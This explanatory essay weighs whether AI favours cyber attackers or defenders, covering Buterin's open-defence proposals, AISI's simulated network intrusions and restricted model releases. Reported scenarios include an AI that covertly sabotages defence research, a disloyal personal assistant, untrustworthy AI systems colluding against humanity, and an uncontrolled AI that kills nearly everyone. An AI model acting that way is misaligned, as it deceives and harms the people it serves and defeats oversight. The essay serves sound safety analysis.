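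Many organisations have several layers of protection, so a single flaw is often not enough to do serious harm. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of five layers, one attack in 100,000 succeeds. If AI raises the chance to 20% per layer, about one in 3,100 succeeds, so the same number of attacks causes 32 times as many breaches. Two more layers would almost cancel out this increase. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that outcomes are similarly sensitive to the relative speed of attackers and defenders. It adds that defenders can slow things down on purpose, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, while attackers often have to move slowly to avoid detection.

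*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the overall balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. The scaling model gives another reason to be wary of the question, because the same improvement in AI can help a company that is close to finding all its flaws and hurt one that has barely started looking.

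### Buterin's case for open defences

Buterin applied similar reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build superhuman AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI that nobody controls kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

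He proposed defences that would be open to everyone. Against disease, he estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He thought a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. By the usual estimates, each measles case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough to stop measles but a tenfold one would be too small.

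For software, he expected the "endgame" to favour defenders strongly, because developers could use publicly available AI to find every serious flaw before releasing a program. His evidence was a decline in bug rates, based on figures an AI research tool had compiled for him, which is weak support for such a strong claim. He accepted that flaws would remain in less important software and wherever programmers struggle to specify what people want.

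Against manipulation, he wanted people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. It wouldn't need to match the manipulator, since a slightly less capable analyst could still help a person facing a brilliant persuader. Wachowiak and colleagues' results with weak protective assistants support this, at least against hidden sales tricks.

Buterin also argued that the world's second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest. If the strongest can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. But the second-strongest AI would presumably belong to another large developer or a state, so ordinary people's safety would depend on rivalry between incumbents and on someone being willing to share the defences.

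Buterin named three preconditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the leading AI must be unable to disable all their systems at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He called his arguments speculative and still favoured slowing the development of superintelligence. He also thought that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an attack.

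### Kokotajlo's objections and Davidson's answers

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), his repost of Buterin's essay. He expected power to be too concentrated by then for Buterin's plan to work. He pictured the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their rivals during 2028. The new technologies Buterin counts on would still arrive, but nearly all would come from the same few AI systems, whose goals would conflict with humanity's.

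He also thought that a lead of six months would probably be too long for defenders to overcome. Whether it would be depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, an AI with a six-month lead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Kokotajlo would have been more hopeful if several companies had stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the work of making a system trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

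The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less when both sides need years to build things in the physical world. If a hostile AI takes four years to build its factories, a defender that starts six months late still has three and a half years. His reply is much weaker for attacks that need only software. Davidson also concluded from Buterin's argument that if one trustworthy AI can hold off an untrustworthy one, merging all the laboratories into a single project would be dangerous. It would remove the chance that at least one of them builds a trustworthy AI.

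Kokotajlo's most serious objection was that nobody in this scenario knows how to make AI loyal to anyone. A personal assistant built from an untrustworthy model might work against its owner. The AI could also sabotage defence research without attracting suspicion by running impressive projects that don't threaten it and neglecting the ones that do.

Davidson proposed testing for sabotage by having the company's staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising defence projects while human experts write their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the model not to sabotage the work. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the missing ideas meant. Critics of OpenAI can already list reforms that it has not made, he said, but the public can't tell whether it is acting in bad faith or just has other priorities. He conceded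 that the test would be more promising if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he expected its leaders to trust it. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to make the effort.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, worried that several untrustworthy systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by informing on the others, since people can back their promises with legal institutions. Finnveden liked the idea of offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough.

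Buterin also preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo thought the right choice depends on the threat, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He pointed out that nobody had prepared an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

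Kokotajlo nevertheless shared Buterin's concerns about relying on a single dominant AI and about blanket hostility to open-weight models. Their dispute is also relevant to ordinary products. An assistant with no hidden goals can still be disloyal to its user if the company that runs it earns money from advertisers. Running an open-weight model at home removes that conflict of interest, but the user still has to trust whoever trained it.

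### What happened on simulated networks

Cyber security is a more immediate test because AI systems can already attack computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without human help. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its May update (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) and its December test.

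| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Small and undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimated that the undefended network would take a human expert about 20 hours. The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance, but the later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

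AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much more striking result from December, in which both models compromised a hardened network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

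The tests left out much of what protects a real company. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. It was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article about using frontier models for its own defence, adds that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

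Even so, the improvement since April is hard to explain away. Irregular, a company that works with OpenAI, found a large jump on a different set of tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these experiments measures the balance between attack and defence, because no AI defended the networks. A fairer test would have a second model repair the network beforehand and monitor it during the attack, and would vary each model's capability.

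### Who can install the fix

The security specialist Bruce Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026), he cites Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. He thinks software makers will eventually have AI find and fix flaws as a normal part of development.

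He is much more worried about the near future. Finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. Many systems can't receive fixes, and many others don't get the fixes that exist. This is consistent with the scaling model, in which some defenders reach the safe stage years before others.

Large software companies are best placed to defend themselves because they have security staff, own the code, and can send a fix to millions of devices. Those fixes also protect customers who have never used AI.

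Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies, by contrast, rely on old software and few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after AISI's December test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they can't maintain.

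A two-week delay in installing security updates used to be less dangerous. A published fix shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Suppose they need 20 days to use this information. A firm that updates after 14 days is then safe from them. If AI cuts the 20 days to two, the same firm is exposed for 12 days after every fix.

Murphy and Stone also think many small firms have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and their time was too expensive to spend on small targets. For example, a criminal won't spend a week of work worth $3,000 to earn $2,000 from breaking into a small firm. But if an AI attempt costs $168, such attacks are profitable even if only one in ten succeeds. Cheap AI could therefore expose the firms that have relied most on being too small to be worth attacking.

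Volunteers who maintain free software may have the skill to fix flaws but not the time. If each of Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities took one person a day to fix, a team of 30 would need about nine working days, while a volunteer with one free day a week would need more than five years. AI can write many of the fixes, but somebody still has to check them. Large companies often depend on software that volunteers maintain. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free software OpenSSL that affected a large share of the world's secure websites. Only one person was working full-time on OpenSSL at the time.

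Households depend almost entirely on others for their security. Someone whose recent phone gets fixes automatically may be better protected than a small firm with an old server. But a ten-year-old router may never get another update, and an AI assistant that finds a flaw in it can only recommend replacing it. Much of a person's information is also on computers that belong to their landlord, doctor or government. Engadget mentions in its report on the December test that an AI-powered attack had put some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. The department pays benefits and pensions, so a failure there can hurt even careful people.

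Schneier extends the argument from software to laws. AI that finds flaws in code can probably find loopholes in tax rules and regulations too. Software companies can fix a flaw in days, but legislatures usually take years to close a loophole, and those who profit from it lobby to keep it open. Size is an advantage here, unlike with phone updates. A gap in tenancy law worth $200 a year per lease gives a landlord with 500 flats $100,000 a year, so he can afford a long search for it. A tenant who finds a similar gap in her favour saves only $200 a year, though other tenants could save too if she shared it.

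### Giving selected defenders a head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, was worth over $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Partners also later received the improved version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but similarly limited its most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

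In the scaling model, a head start lets the defender raise D before the attacker can raise A. If a browser maker finds and fixes eight of ten flaws before anyone else has the AI model, an attacker who later finds all ten can use only two. The fixes also protect everyone who uses the browser, so restricting a tool to a large company need not restrict its benefits to that company.

The head start may be short. AISI found that GPT-5.5, already on general sale, performed about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on the undefended network. Schneier says the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Open-weight models lagged by six to ten months on cyber tasks in AISI's own 2025 tests, and that lag has since shrunk to about four to seven months. Four months is probably too short to replace old equipment in a hospital, though it is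 plenty of time to fix a browser.

Schneier also questions Anthropic's motives. Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, and he thinks the company lacked the computing power for a general release. Calling a model too dangerous to sell can make its developer look more valuable. Schneier still accepts that the danger is real.

Restricted release favours incumbents even if the developer has good intentions. The organisations that matter most to security are often the largest, so they get the model first. They can use it to find flaws in software that only they use, gain experience with it and sell better security products, while a small security firm competes without it. The developer chooses the partners, and a firm it leaves out may have nobody to appeal to. OpenAI's early GPT-4 customers gained a similar advantage, although they were not given early access for security reasons.

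In the meantime, a small firm could remove many flaws with a model that is already on sale. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a test copy of one of its own systems, all of them found problems worth fixing. But if the firm's model finds six of ten flaws and the attacker's finds those six and three more, the attacker can still use those three. The firm can find them when it gets the better model, though someone may have used them by then.

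### Wider access and malicious users

One argument for giving more people the best models is that so many systems need protection. A few dozen selected companies can check the programs that everyone uses, but they won't check the booking system that a clinic paid a local programmer to write. Only the clinic, or someone working for it, has a reason to do that. Outsiders may also notice flaws that a company's own staff have missed.

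The case against wide access is that a few malicious users can do a lot of damage. If one user in 100,000 wanted to attack others, a model with a million users would have ten attackers, each able to run many attacks at once. The other 999,990 users might do nothing to improve their defences. Wide access could therefore make the average person less safe even if nearly everyone who has it is honest.

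*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) summarises earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publication helps attackers. Publication gives attackers less help if they would have got the same knowledge anyway, and it helps defenders less if solutions are hard to spread. Publishing ordinary software often favours defence, but Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI models would increasingly favour attackers as the models became more capable.

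Solutions spread much more easily in software than in biology. A company can send the same update to a billion phones overnight, but a new vaccine needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very good model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In such fields, a defender with the better AI could still lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may make this worse.

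In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not detectably help beginners. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about whether AI helps people with training.

Buterin responds to the case against access by arguing that restriction is also dangerous. If only one developer or government has the best AI, it may turn out to be the attacker, and nobody else can build defences against it. He was most worried about military use, which treaties and company policies often exempt. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* is doubtful that technology can settle the matter either way. It argues that the effects of a defensive technology depend mostly on strategy and politics, and that missile defences, for example, can make a rival feel less secure. It still describes some defensive work on AI and biology as promising.

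Developers can offer wider access to some capabilities than to others. A developer could let any small firm check its own code through an online service, while refusing requests about other people's networks or dangerous pathogens. It could also watch for misuse and close accounts, though some attackers would get past these controls. Publishing a model's parameters requires more caution, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But a clinic that relied on the online service would be protected only as long as the developer was willing to sell it.
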